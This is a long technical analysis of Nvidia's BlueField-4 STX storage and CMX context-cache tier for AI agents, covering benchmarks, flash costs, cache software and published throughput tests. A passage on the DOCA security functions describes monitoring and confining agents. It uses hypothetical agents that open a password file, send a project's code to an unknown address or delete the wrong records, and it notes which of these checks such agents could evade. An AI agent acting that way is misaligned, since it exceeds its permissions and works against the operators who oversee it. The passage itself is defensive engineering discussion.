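STX therefore removes four of the six copies and takes the x86 CPU out of the path at both ends. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture for agentic AI at GTC 2026* (2026) describes the same division of work, with BlueField-4 controlling the SSDs and handling encryption and data integrity. The BlueField-4 datasheet lists hardware for encrypting both stored data and data on the network, along with T10, a standard way to attach check data to each block.

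According to Lockwood, the storage servers act as plain boxes of drives, while the BlueField-4 in each GPU server locates the block and runs the logic that combines many such boxes into one distributed cache. An STX server therefore depends on a matching processor and matching software in the GPU server.

A write moves data in the opposite direction and involves more work that could be saved. On the ordinary path, the host CPU copies the block out of GPU memory and into network buffers. The storage server's CPU then compresses the block, encrypts it, calculates a checksum and adds redundancy so the data survives the loss of a drive. It may also send copies to other servers and wait for their replies before confirming the write. If a system keeps three copies, saving a 43 GB context means writing 129 GB to flash.

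On the STX path, the network adapters move the block from the GPU server's memory to the storage processor, which writes it to a drive only once because the GPUs can recompute the cache if it is lost. This saving comes from the decision not to store extra copies rather than from the chip, and it also cuts drive wear by two-thirds.

Avoiding most of these copies doesn't require STX either, because an x86 storage server with an RDMA adapter can also send data straight into GPU memory. Cloudian developed an RDMA version of its object storage before STX. It says this version sustains over 200 GB a second, three times as much as its flash storage without RDMA, and cuts the GPU servers' CPU use by 45%. Compared with a well-built server of that kind, STX removes only the x86 processor and the data services that a disposable cache doesn't need.

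The DPU seems well suited to moving data. According to Nvidia's figures from Hot Chips, the Grace version used 8 of its 64 cores to handle 1.6 terabits a second of NVMe traffic over a network. (Its port is rated at 800 gigabits, so the figure presumably counts both directions.) With 16 cores, it reached 20 million storage operations a second, leaving most of the cores free for other work.

### The August benchmarks

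In an August 2026 article, Nvidia published measurements of how fast a Vera CPU handles common storage tasks compared with an x86 CPU. The tests did not cover the DPU in the compute trays, which is based on Grace. Nvidia does not say there whether the Vera CPU was inside a BlueField-4 STX processor or how many memory modules it had.

Each test ran as a single process on data already in memory, with no files, disks or network involved. Nvidia used common libraries such as OpenSSL for encryption and Zstandard and LZ4 for compression, and tuned the code for both kinds of processor. It did not name the x86 model in the article's text. The results are the largest gains Nvidia measured for each task:

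| Task | When storage needs it | Vera's speed relative to x86 |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 encryption | Write | 1.43 times |
| AES-128 decryption | Read | 1.29 times |
| Compression | Write | 3.29 times |
| Decompression | Read | 1.72 times |
| CRC32C checksums | Both | 3.67 times |
| Reed-Solomon recovery | After a drive or server fails | 3.26 times |
| Compression, then encryption | Write | 3.21 times |

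CRC32C calculates a short number from a block of data, so that software can later detect accidental damage. Reed-Solomon coding stores extra data that a system can use to rebuild missing pieces.

The gains on reads are mostly smaller than those on writes, yet a read is what keeps a paused agent waiting. And the combined test adds little to the compression test. Going by the separate results, a combined gain of 3.21 means that encryption took only about 2% of the x86 processor's time, with compression taking the rest. (This assumes all three results came from similar settings.)

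Several of these tasks matter little for a KV cache. CMX can do without Reed-Solomon coding because the cache is disposable. General-purpose compression probably saves little space on numbers already reduced to 4 bits. Encryption and integrity checks are useful, but BlueField's dedicated hardware can handle them instead of the CPU cores. The benchmarks are more relevant to the wider uses of STX, where storage companies run their full software on Vera and store data that customers must not lose.

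Memory could also affect the speed. Checksums are quick to calculate, so when many cores are running, the speed often depends on how fast memory delivers the data. If Nvidia tested a Vera with all its memory modules installed, a CMX server with a quarter of them might not match the result.

A faster CPU shortens only the CPU's share of the work. If decryption and checks took a tenth of the time needed to fetch a cache, making them three times as fast would shorten the fetch by less than 7%. Nvidia notes that measuring the effect on a complete storage system or on GPUs would require end-to-end tests. The benchmarks therefore can't support the claim of five times the inference throughput. They don't settle the energy claim either. Nvidia reports better performance per watt on selected tasks but gives no figures in the text, and a 450-watt Vera draws about as much power as a high-end x86 server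 processor.

### Vault, Argus and Flow

The security functions Nvidia added on May 31 rely on BlueField sitting between an agent's machine and anything the agent might access. The checks run on a separate processor, so software on the machine can't switch them off. Lockwood gives the clearest account of what each function does.

DOCA Vault intercepts requests for files and can refuse them. If a coding agent has permission to read one project and tries to open a file of passwords, Vault can block the request before any data moves. Vault depends on virtio-fs, which lets a machine use a file system provided from outside it. Here the BlueField would provide the file system, so every request would pass through the BlueField first.

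DOCA Argus inspects the host machine's memory and sends its findings to a separate security product. It can reveal a suspicious program that has not yet opened a file or sent anything. According to Lockwood, Argus does not block anything itself, so the response depends on the security product.

DOCA Flow intercepts network traffic and can inspect or stop it. If the agent tried to send the project's code to an unknown address, Flow could cut the connection. When an agent encrypts its traffic, a network filter can generally still detect the data's destination but not its contents.

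None of these checks can easily catch an agent that misuses its legitimate access. An agent with permission to edit a database can delete the wrong records, and the request will look much like a valid one.

At least some of the STX-branded functions have to run outside the STX rack. Argus reads the memory of the machine where an agent runs, so it needs a BlueField in that machine. Vault seems to need one there too, because of its link to virtio-fs. Buying an STX rack would therefore not protect agents on servers without a BlueField.

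Nvidia claims that STX with DOCA detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "existing agentless runtime solutions" and enforces its rules at up to 800 gigabits a second. Nvidia doesn't name a rival product for the first figure. The second figure equals the speed of one network port, so Nvidia is in effect claiming that the checks don't slow traffic.

MinIO, a partner that sells object storage, said it would use Vault to enforce security on S3 requests. S3 is a web-style interface, introduced by Amazon, that programs use to fetch data from object storage instead of opening files. Lockwood objects that Vault handles only files, and concludes that MinIO is incompatible with Vera BlueField-4 STX.

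The objection to MinIO's wording seems sound. In its announcement, Nvidia refers to "file-based data access" and doesn't mention S3. But the conclusion is too strong, because MinIO's software could run on STX servers without Vault, and Nvidia lists MinIO among the companies building STX products. Vault may also have changed since May. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia said at Hot Chips that Flow, Vault and Argus together take account of "file, object, processor, and network context". That could mean support for object storage, but it isn't proof that Vault can block an S3 request.

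Lockwood discloses having helped create the security design of VAST Data, another storage company that works with STX, and so is not a neutral judge. In that design, VAST's policy software passes some enforcement to BlueField-4 and adjusts its rules using information from the security company CrowdStrike. Lockwood considers the plan reasonable, and finds no specific integration in the announcements by two other partners, DDN and WEKA. The technical point about Vault doesn't depend on Lockwood's involvement with VAST, but the ranking of the partners might.

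By November, Nvidia was also promoting Sentry, a function that monitors AI agents from the BlueField and can quarantine one within milliseconds, even if an attacker controls the host. Sentry would add the ability to act, which Lockwood said Argus lacked.

### Flash supply and cost

A storage rack with 384 drives of 60 TB gives each GPU in the POD about 20 TB of flash. Matching the full network bandwidth of the compute trays would take four and a half racks, or 1,728 drives. Those drives would hold 104 PB, a capacity few operators would need.

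Using smaller drives is one way to reduce the cost of flash, which depends on the number of terabytes. A server's bandwidth depends mainly on the number of drives and ports, so the same 1,728 drives at 15 TB each would hold 26 PB, a quarter as much, with similar read speeds. However, a drive a quarter of the size can absorb only a quarter as much writing before it wears out, so the software would have to save data more selectively.

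Drives also have to work with the new design before vendors can sell them in it. In March, Supermicro still called its STX server a prototype and expected to test drives from Micron, Samsung, Phison and others for it. With memory chips scarce this year, a short list of approved drives could delay deliveries and raise prices.

If flash cost $200 a terabyte, a round figure chosen only for illustration, the drives in one 23 PB rack would cost $4.6 million. Doubling the price would add another $4.6 million, or about $4,000 for each of the 1,152 GPUs the rack serves.

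The price of flash also affects how long a cache is worth keeping. At $200 a terabyte, space for a 43 GB Llama context costs $8.60, or about 0.02 cents an hour over five years. Recomputing the context takes 4 seconds of GPU time, which costs about 0.56 cents if a GPU costs $5 an hour, so keeping the cache is cheaper for about the first 28 hours. If the price of flash doubles, that falls to 14 hours, and it may no longer be worth keeping a paused agent's cache from the evening until the next afternoon. Including the cost of servers, power and networking would shorten both times.

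A model with a small cache is much less sensitive to the shortage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only 0.12 GB of cache for a context of the same length, and recomputing that cache takes 0.2 seconds. Under the same assumptions, storing the cache costs less than recomputing it if it is reused within about 21 days at $200 a terabyte, or within about 11 days at $400.

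## How CMX moves context between flash and GPUs

An STX rack can hold the caches of thousands of paused agents, but each cache must be back in host or GPU memory when its agent resumes. Software on the GPU servers and on the BlueField-4 processors at both ends of the network selects which caches to move to flash, then locates and retrieves them.

### Flash for data that GPUs can recompute

The G3.5 tier is flash that a whole pod shares over Ethernet, and it holds only KV cache that the GPUs could recompute. Nvidia promises petabytes of this flash per pod. In January, Huang put the capacity at about 16 TB per GPU, enough for about 370 full-length Llama contexts of 43 GB each.

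Ordinary shared storage replicates data, checks it in the background, and saves a durable record of where everything is before it confirms a write. CMX can skip all three because the GPUs can run prefill again if a drive fails and the next lookup finds nothing.

CMX keeps encryption and checksums. The checksums matter because a missing block only delays the model, but a damaged one would put wrong numbers into the attention calculation, and the model would continue without any error message.

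NAND Research doubts that recomputing lost caches always takes less energy than protecting them. The earlier examples allow a rough check. A 1.44 PB storage server holds about 33,000 full Llama contexts. Recomputing all of them at 4 seconds each takes 37 GPU-hours, or about 73 kilowatt-hours at an assumed 2 kilowatts per GPU. A second server holding copies would use at least 22 kilowatt-hours a day for its CPUs alone, so the copies save energy only if the first server loses everything more than about twice a week. The difference in cost is much larger. Recomputing everything once takes $183 of GPU time at $5 an hour, while another set of drives costs $288,000 at $200 a terabyte.

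The delay could be a bigger problem than the energy. If all 33,000 agents resumed right after the failure, prefill would occupy every GPU in the POD for almost two minutes. Only the loss of a storage server or its drives forces recomputation, because when a GPU server fails, any other server can read the caches that the failed one had written to flash. DDN, which sells durable storage, argues that inference services need a persistent cache so that interrupted requests can resume after a machine fails, but CMX already covers the failure of a GPU server.

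In its January post, Nvidia assigned the inactive caches of long conversations to durable G4 storage rather than the disposable tier if a later session might need them.

### The software involved

| Software | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | Across the GPU servers | Sends each request to a suitable server and manages the caches |
| KV Block Manager (KVBM), part of Dynamo | Each GPU server | Tracks blocks of cache and moves them between tiers |
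| NIXL, a transfer library | Each GPU server | Carries out the transfers between memory and storage |
| Grove | Across the racks | Places the parts of a model service on particular racks |
| DOCA Memos | BlueField-4 processors | Stores and fetches cache blocks by key |

An inference engine such as vLLM or TensorRT-LLM runs the model itself, and the agent program that calls it is known as the harness.

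NIXL reaches each kind of storage through a plug-in, so storage companies can connect their products without changing Dynamo. MemKV, a cache store that MinIO built for the STX design, connects this way. MinIO tells operators to put its plug-in in NIXL's directory and select it in KVBM's settings. Converge Digest reports that MinIO markets MemKV as a G3.5 layer, but KVBM has no tier of that name. According to the *kvbm-logical 1.2.1* documentation on docs.rs, KVBM manages G1 to G3 directly and leaves G4 to an outside service. MemKV's settings label it as remote storage, so KVBM apparently treats at least this G3.5 product much like G4.

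### One turn of an agent

The coding agent from earlier has a 50,000-token history and runs on a model with Llama's dimensions. A test run has just added 2,000 tokens of output, and the harness sends the whole 52,000-token prompt to Dynamo.

**Hashing the prompt.** Dynamo divides the prompt into equal blocks and computes a hash for each, a short number that serves as the block's name. Each hash also depends on the previous block's hash, so it identifies all the text up to that point. If a block has 256 tokens, two prompts that match for 10,000 tokens and then differ share their first 39 hashes but no later ones. The agent's old history fills 195 such blocks of 84 MB each, or 16.4 GB.

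Dynamo's router keeps an index of which servers hold which cache blocks. It compares the prompt's hashes with the index, then picks the server with the lowest weighted total of missing blocks and current decode work. *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo*, a March post for Nvidia (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026), points out that without this step, an agent's second request has a one-in-N chance of reaching the same server as its first, where N is the number of servers. Operators can change the weights, for example to favor cached blocks more strongly when prompts are long.

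Shared flash reduces the time lost when the router picks a server that doesn't hold the agent's cache in HBM. If the server that holds it is overloaded, the router can pick an idle one, which fetches the 16.4 GB cache in 0.16 seconds over an 800-gigabit link. Recomputing the same history would take about one second at 10 petaflops. Nvidia's *Releases* lists "tiered KV indexing" in the router as an addition in Dynamo 1.5.0, released in September. This presumably lets the router account for whether a block is in GPU memory or somewhere slower.

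Before a request arrives, Grove places model services on racks based partly on where cached data is stored, so that work moved to another server can still reach its context.

**Fetching.** KVBM on the chosen server searches GPU memory, then host memory and local drives, for the 195 blocks and requests the rest through NIXL. In the CMX design, DOCA Memos turns this into a request for particular keys. The BlueField-4 in the compute tray, which is the initiator, sends the request over RDMA and, according to Nvidia, enforces isolated access to the storage. The BlueField-4 STX processor in the storage rack, which is the target, finds the blocks, reads them from flash, and sends them to the GPU server's host or GPU memory. CMX supports a version of the NVMe protocol that accepts keys, so software doesn't have to translate each key into an address on a drive.

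The arriving data also has to match the new server's memory layout. One server may split each layer's cache among four GPUs and another among eight, so they arrange the same block differently. Servers therefore exchange descriptions of their layouts before any transfer. Without that exchange, fetches between servers would corrupt data or misalign tokens, according to Nvidia's *KVBM Design*.

**Generating.** The engine runs prefill on the remaining 2,080 tokens, which are the 2,000 new ones and the 80 at the end of the old history that didn't fill a block, and then starts decoding. Many operators run prefill and decode on different servers, in which case NIXL transfers the cache from the prefill server to the decode server. On the next turn, the prefill server also needs the cache for the tokens generated in the previous turn, which exists only on the decode server. Saving that cache to shared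 storage lets both servers read it.

Once a block is full and KVBM has registered its hash, the block can be reused and no longer changes. KVBM then copies it from GPU memory to host memory and on to flash, without waiting for GPU memory to run out. Several GPUs can hold the same block, but KVBM keeps only one copy per hash in each tier below GPU memory, according to the code documentation on docs.rs.

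Evicting a block from GPU memory takes almost no time because a copy usually exists in a lower storage tier. The engine marks the space as empty, and KVBM publishes an event so that other software can delete its record of the block. By default, the engine evicts the blocks that have gone unused the longest, which Fu and colleagues found suits agents poorly. Dynamo therefore accepts hints from the harness, which can give a request a priority, an estimated output length, and a period during which its cache should stay in place. As of March, this cache protection applied only on one server and didn't follow an agent to another.

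Some cache blocks aren't worth saving. Reasoning makes up about 40% of the tokens a model generates, according to Nvidia, and its cache usually isn't used again once the reasoning is finished. The same is true of a sub-agent's cache once the sub-agent finishes. When an agent reaches its context limit and condenses 175,000 tokens of history into 40,000, most of its old cache also becomes useless. Dhanani and Kosec were exploring ways to mark such blocks so that they never reach shared storage.

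### Prestaging

Prestaging means fetching a cache before the agent needs it, so the transfer happens while a tool is still running. The 16.4 GB cache takes 0.16 seconds to transfer at 800 gigabits a second. Nvidia says a typical pause for a tool call lasts 2 to 30 seconds. In a two-second call, the fetch has to start within the first 1.84 seconds. If the four GPUs that share a BlueField-4 all fetch caches of this size at once, each transfer takes 0.66 seconds and has to start within the first 1.34 seconds.

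Many tool calls are much shorter, though, with a median of 0.3 seconds in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. At full link speed, the cache could be out of HBM for only 0.14 seconds before the fetch had to start. With four GPUs sharing the link, the fetch would take longer than the call. These caches should stay in GPU memory. Nvidia also promotes the Vera CPU for running tools faster, which would leave less time for a fetch but also fewer pauses that require one.

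The software has to predict when the tool will finish to start the fetch at the right moment. The harness is best placed to do this, since it can record how long similar calls took. If the tool finishes earlier than expected, the agent waits for the rest of the transfer, which is no worse than fetching on demand. If the fetch starts too early, the cache takes up HBM before the agent needs it.

The software can fetch the cache into host memory several seconds early and move it into HBM only when the result arrives, so the cache doesn't take up HBM while it waits. Nvidia rates the link between a Vera CPU and its GPUs at 1.8 TB a second, and even at half that rate, this last move takes 0.02 seconds. Pauses for a human reply are harder to predict, so the fetch from flash may not start until the user's message arrives, which would delay the first new token by the full duration of the fetch.

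How much of this works today is unclear. In January, Nvidia described prestaging as part of the platform and attributed much of its fivefold throughput claim to it. In March, Dhanani and Kosec wrote that the hooks a harness would use to request a fetch were still being built. Dynamo already supported a related hint to start preparing a prompt's cache on a likely server before the full request is ready. The short summaries of Dynamo's releases up to version 1.6.0, from October 22, mention neither prefetching nor CMX, although they may leave out smaller features. In November, Elmeleegy wrote in the present tense that Dynamo returns context from CMX before reuse. Operators considering CMX should check whether their own harness can trigger prestaging, because if the fetch starts only when the agent resumes, the agent has to wait for it even with a fast storage rack.

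### What can go wrong

A late fetch delays the agent waiting for it, but the GPUs can serve other agents in the meantime if the engine schedules transfers separately from computation. A fetch that never finishes is worse. Nvidia's *KVBM Guide* describes how loading from disk can hang indefinitely and block requests when the software runs in containers, because Nvidia's direct-storage software can't identify the drive behind the cache folder. In MemKV, a lock caused 88% of loads to time out when many ran at once, until MinIO (2026) fixed it in May. Engines therefore need a time limit after which they give up on a fetch and recompute the context.

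When cached blocks are rarely reused, the extra tiers can make serving slower than having none, because the servers use bandwidth on copies that are never read. Nvidia also advises making each tier at least as large as the one above it. If the GPUs have 100 GB for cache and the host has only 50 GB, the host fills up first and holds little that isn't already in HBM, but KVBM still copies blocks out after every pass through the model.

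Many GPUs may need the same block at once, for example when a popular agent's instructions change and every server has to load the new cache. If all 1,152 GPUs in a POD read one 84 MB block, a single drive delivering 16 GB a second would need about six seconds to supply them. If the storage processor instead reads the block once and keeps it in its own memory, a server with 400 GB a second of network bandwidth can send all the copies in a quarter of a second. Storage software should therefore detect popular blocks, and KVBM publishes events that vendors can use for this.

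For models such as DeepSeek's, where every GPU in a group needs the same compressed cache, KVBM can also have one GPU load the cache and broadcast it to the others. In a group of eight, this cuts reads from storage by seven-eighths. The option is off by default.

Outdated information about a block's location is mostly harmless. KVBM may send its events in batches about every ten seconds, so a vendor's index can list a block that is already gone. The fetch then fails and the engine recomputes the block. Updating the model's weights is more dangerous. The same prompt then produces different keys and values, but a hash computed from the tokens alone would still match the old block. The engine would load that block and generate text from outdated keys and values, possibly with no obvious sign of a fault.

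The usual remedy is to mix a value, called a salt, into the hash. KVBM's design document includes a salt but doesn't specify what it should contain. If it covers the model version, any fine-tuning and the number format, old blocks won't match a new model. But every paused agent then loses its cache when the model is updated. A GPU with 370 full Llama contexts would need about 25 minutes to rebuild them, so operators have a reason to let running sessions finish on the old version.

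Software bugs can also damage the data. In June, MinIO (2026) fixed an error in MemKV that cut off reads of values larger than 2 MiB. With Llama's layout, even a 16-token block takes 5.2 MB, so a plug-in that stored each block as a single value would have had its reads cut off.

When customers share a cache, one can learn what another has sent by timing responses, because the model produces its first output token sooner when the prompt's text is already cached. For example, a law firm might start every prompt with a standard template that includes a client's name. Another customer who knows the template could send it with different names, and a fast response would suggest that the firm has used that name. The attacker has to match a full block exactly, so the method works only when nearly all of the text is known. Encrypting the stored data doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never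 reads the cache.

Giving each customer a separate salt prevents it but requires storing common text many times. With Llama's layout, a public set of instructions 10,000 tokens long takes 3.3 GB. Copies for 1,000 customers would take 3.3 TB, a tiny part of a pod's flash, so the flash seems to have enough room for them, although each copy also takes up HBM while in use. Nvidia describes the storage processor as enforcing "tenant policy" but doesn't explain whether that includes separate hashes.

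KVBM limits flash wear with a filter that is on by default. Each block starts with a score of 1, which doubles whenever a request reuses the block and falls by 1 at regular intervals. Only blocks with a score of at least 2 move from host memory to disk, so the cache for text that is used once is never written to flash. An agent's history normally reaches that score at its next model call, often within seconds. But if a user submits a long document, asks one question and returns hours later, the document's cache may never have reached flash, and the GPUs will then have to process the document again.

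### Whether CMX is stateless

Nvidia called its approach "stateless" in January and promises on its CMX product page that applications stay stateless while CMX routes and reuses caches. A stateless service handles each request without relying on a record of earlier ones, which makes it easy to add or replace machines. NAND Research objects that "stateless" describes only the individual blocks. An agent's context across many turns is session information, and frameworks such as Dynamo still have to track where its blocks are, whether they are valid and which servers share them.

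The software supports that objection. Dynamo's router has a global index, KVBM moves every block through a series of recorded states, and the engine has to track which caches the harness has marked for protection. The BlueField processors hold state too. Nvidia's own article on BlueField lists tracking KV metadata among the storage processor's jobs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Introduces BlueField-4 to Power AI-Native Storage* reported that managing cache placement in hardware eliminates metadata overhead, but the metadata work has moved from a general-purpose server to the BlueField, and there is probably less of it.

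Nvidia's term is defensible in a narrower sense. The harness sends the full prompt every time, so a new server can continue the task without any record of the agent, and the conversation survives the loss of the cache records. But if the index disappeared, servers couldn't find any valid blocks still in flash, and every returning agent would need a full prefill until the software had rebuilt the index or the cache.

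## What tests show about keeping context on flash

Keeping agents' context on flash can raise a GPU server's throughput severalfold, but only when the contexts in use no longer fit in GPU and host memory. In academic tests from 2026, loading a cache sometimes took longer than recomputing it. The tests used host memory, local SSDs or other companies' network storage rather than CMX, so they indicate how large a gain is plausible but can't confirm Nvidia's figures.

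### Nvidia's figures

| Claim | Product | What Nvidia compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 times the tokens per second | CMX | "Traditional storage" |
| Up to 5 times the power efficiency | CMX | "Traditional storage-based approaches" |
| Up to 4 times the energy efficiency | STX | "Traditional CPU architectures for high-performance storage" |
| 2 times the pages ingested per second | STX | Not stated separately |

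In the two CMX claims, "traditional storage" seems to mean shared general-purpose systems built to store data durably. Nvidia does not say in its June overview whether the GPUs in the comparison reloaded caches from such a system or recomputed them. The STX energy claim compares the design with storage servers that run on ordinary CPUs. The "pages" in the last claim are presumably pages of company documents, which software has to index before an AI model can search them. If so, the claim is irrelevant to cached context.

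The overview applies the power claim only to "KV cache operations" in a table, but to long-context inference as a whole in the text. If storage uses 5% of a site's power, making storage five times as efficient saves 4% of the total. The broader claim may just restate the throughput claim, because racks that produce five times as many tokens at the same power are also five times as efficient.

VentureBeat notes that the baseline is missing, as does the drive maker Solidigm in *Understanding CMX (Context Memory eXtension) in Data Storage for AI*. In August the research firm Futurum still found no published test configuration, and in *NVIDIA AI Storage Goes Open at FMS 2026* it called the figures "marketing exhibits rather than procurement inputs". Elmeleegy's November passage explains where CMX fits among the memory tiers but gives no speed figure.

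### How a fivefold gain can arise

A simple model shows what a fivefold gain requires. Let *P* be the GPU time needed to prefill a whole prompt, *h* the share of the prompt found in the cache, *L* the time to load a cache of the whole prompt, and *D* the GPU time for decode and everything else. If the GPU waits during loading, the gain over recomputing everything is:

gain = (P + D) ÷ ((1 − h) × P + h × L + D)

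The table leaves out *D*, which makes the gains as large as possible:

| Share of prompt in cache | Loading is instant | Loading takes 10% as long as recomputing | 50% as long | Equally long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 95.7% | 23 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

The last row uses the cached share of the prompt that Zhu and colleagues measured for coding agents. With a share that high, a fivefold gain over recomputation is easy to reach if loading is fast. There is no gain when loading takes as long as recomputing, whatever the share. Decode also limits the gain. If *D* is a quarter of *P*, the gain cannot exceed five, even if the whole prompt is cached and loads instantly.

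A GPU loses less time if it works on other requests while caches load. The gain then disappears only when the storage link takes longer to deliver the caches than the GPU would take to do all the work itself.

But Nvidia compares CMX with other storage, which could hold the same caches. Suppose both systems supply 95.7% of the prompt, and CMX loads that part in a tenth of the time needed to recompute it. CMX would be five times as fast overall if the other system took nearly seven times as long to load the same part. If the other system took only twice as long, CMX would be 1.7 times as fast. CMX could also be five times as fast if both systems loaded at the same speed but the other was so small that it supplied only about a third of the prompt.

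Comparison with a poor baseline would produce the same fivefold figure. In *Tutti*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Llama3-8B on an H100 GPU, using 64,000-token prompts with three-quarters of the tokens already cached. When LMCache loaded the caches from SSDs one layer at a time, the GPU spent about 80% of its time waiting, so removing the wait would make the system five times as fast. But with the newer of two versions of the serving software, recomputing the caches was faster than loading them from the SSDs, so an operator would have done better to switch the SSD cache off. A useful test of CMX therefore has to compare it with recomputation as well as with a rival store.

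### Tests with coding agents

Most of the recent tests build on two earlier systems, Mooncake and LMCache. Mooncake pools the host memory of many servers into a shared cache and sends requests to servers likely to hold the right context. LMCache lets the serving engine vLLM store context in host memory and on SSDs. Both can now use flash, and researchers often use them as baselines for new systems.

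Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving*, came closest to the workload Nvidia has in mind. They replayed recorded Claude Code sessions, averaging 219,000 input tokens per request, on four B200 GPUs running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The systems could use up to 512 GiB of host memory and 2 TiB of local SSD space. Under heavy load, the results were:

| Where caches could be kept | Input from the cache | Tokens per second |
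|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, with or without host memory | 8.6% | 28,000 |
| SSDs as well, with existing software | 71.1% | 61,000–68,000 |
| SSDs as well, with the researchers' FlatCake software | 91.6% | 133,000 |

Adding SSDs more than doubled throughput with existing software, and FlatCake roughly doubled it again on the same drives. FlatCake writes each session's cache to one continuous stretch of a drive, then reads it into GPU memory one layer ahead of the computation. The older systems scatter a session's cache across the drive and often abandon a fetch when their buffers fill.

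FlatCake's total gain of 4.8 times is close to Nvidia's figure, but it is measured against a baseline without flash. The gain over other flash systems is about two times. At a light load of 0.2 requests a second, every cached token was still in GPU memory and flash made almost no difference.

These results also test the model above. If *D* is about 14% of *P* and includes loading time, the model matches FlatCake's gain. With the same assumption, it predicts a gain of 2.5 for the existing SSD software, slightly more than the 2.2 to 2.4 that Huang and colleagues measured. The share of the prompt in the cache seems to explain most of the difference between the systems.

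The baseline had 512 GiB of host memory, which holds about 80 average contexts at the cache size the researchers report. Four Rubin GPUs can have up to 3 TB of host memory between them, enough for about 450 contexts, so a Vera Rubin system would need flash only at a higher load than this server did.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much sharing flash between servers slows reads. A GPU could read local SSDs at 19.3 GiB a second, but at only 6.3 GiB a second when another server had to read the drive and send the data by RDMA. Nvidia designed STX to speed up this path. A published measurement of the same transfer on STX would be more informative than the fivefold claim.

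### Bandwidth and capacity

*DualPath*, from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, provides the best evidence that storage bandwidth can limit agents. The researchers replayed agent sessions on servers with eight Hopper GPUs and one 400-gigabit storage link each. In the longest set of sessions, agents took 157 turns on average and added only 429 tokens per turn, so 98.7% of the input was already cached. Loading cached context through the decode servers as well made batch jobs up to 1.87 times as fast on the 660-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2. That nearly matched an idealized system with no loading delay. In tests on a smaller model, setups with the same usable storage bandwidth ran at about the same speed, even with different numbers of prefill and decode servers.

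*DualPath* also reports that a GPU running DeepSeek-V3.2 must load about 22 GB of cache per petaflop of computation (here, 10¹⁵ operations). A GPU doing 10 petaflops of prefill a second would need to load 220 GB a second to stay busy. If all four GPUs on an NVL72's storage link were running prefill and every cache came from flash, each would get about a ninth of that. Real demand is lower because many GPUs are decoding and many caches are still in faster memory. The older DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 5 GB per petaflop, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model needs more than 100 GB.

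Capacity matters too, and the gain comes suddenly rather than gradually. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientAgent*, replayed 4,427 model calls by coding agents on eight H20 GPUs, with 16 agents active at a time. The model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, and LMCache kept caches in host memory:

| Host memory for caches, per GPU | Input tokens recomputed | Total run time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 million | 212 minutes |
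| 5 GiB | 76.7 million | 209 minutes |
| 10 GiB | 23.5 million | 161 minutes |
| 20 GiB | 5.3 million | 128 minutes |
| 40 GiB | 5.3 million | 124 minutes |

The researchers had estimated that the agents' contexts needed 11.4 GiB per GPU. With 5 GiB, the cache deleted 79% of what it stored before the agent's next call, so the server gained almost nothing from the copying. Above 20 GiB, extra space made little difference. Likewise, the petabytes of storage in an STX rack help only if the agents that will resume have petabytes of context in total.

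On H800 GPUs, the same method slowed every run by 8% to 87%. An H800 has about seven times as much computing power as an H20 for each byte its host link can carry, so recomputing is faster relative to loading. Network bandwidth has also fallen relative to computing power in newer hardware, by a factor of 14.4 between Nvidia's Ampere and Blackwell generations, according to *DualPath*. A gain measured on old GPUs may therefore shrink on Rubin unless the link's bandwidth grows as much as the chip's computing power.

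### When the software is the bottleneck

Faster drives alone often help less than expected. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which increasing SSD bandwidth to 3.3 times its original level raised throughput by only a third. In their own test of Mooncake under heavy load, users waited 12.3 seconds for the first token. Those seconds included 5.0 in queues, 3.0 reading from the SSDs, and 2.0 on computation.

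Qiu and colleagues addressed this by letting the GPU request data from the SSDs without a CPU managing each transfer. Their software, Tutti, read two drives at up to 25.9 GB a second, compared with 11.9 for LMCache's direct-to-GPU method. In a test with 32,000-token prompts, loading ran alongside computation without adding delay until 98.3% of the prompt came from the cache. Tutti also handled twice as many requests as that version of LMCache while keeping the wait for the first token within one second, and cut the cost per token by about 27% in one test.

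Those tests used questions about long documents. When Huang and colleagues ran Tutti with coding agents, it did about as well as the older systems. They were promoting a rival design, but their result suggests that a storage method tuned for one workload may lose its advantage on another. With Llama 3.1 70B on A100 GPUs, FlatCake was well ahead of a direct-to-GPU version of Mooncake at 64,000 tokens but had lower throughput at 128,000.

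Other researchers have found more limits to SSD caches. According to *TripleKV* (2026), loading a long prefix from an SSD can take seconds in vLLM, and a direct path to the GPU can't remove the drive's own delay. *Bridging LLM Serving and CXL-SSDs with Chunk-Aware KV Cache Management* (2026) describes storage and inference threads competing for the CPU's on-chip cache. Separating the threads made response times more consistent, but the drive and its interface still limited speed. *Where Should the KV Cache Live?* (2026) warns against fetching blocks from an SSD during decode, which can take longer than recomputing them. Nvidia intends prestaging to address most of these delays, so a test of CMX without it would provide little evidence about the full design.

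*When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) goes further and calls an SSD tier "generally unnecessary for most workloads", because most cached blocks are useful only briefly, within one session. Huang and colleagues also found that agents reuse context almost immediately, yet flash greatly helped those agents. These findings are compatible because quick reuse makes flash unnecessary only if faster memory can hold all the active sessions, and it could not hold them all when requests were 219,000 tokens long.

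None of these results settle the energy claims. Shao and colleagues, for example, measured run time and computation but not power.

### Rival products and the 30-fold result

Storage companies claim larger gains than Nvidia does. Futurum reports that WEKA claims its Augmented Memory Grid delivers up to ten times the token throughput from the same GPUs. In the model above, a tenfold gain over recomputation requires at least 90% of the prompt to be in the cache, and that minimum assumes instant loading and no decode time. Such a gain is possible for some agents but unlikely in general.

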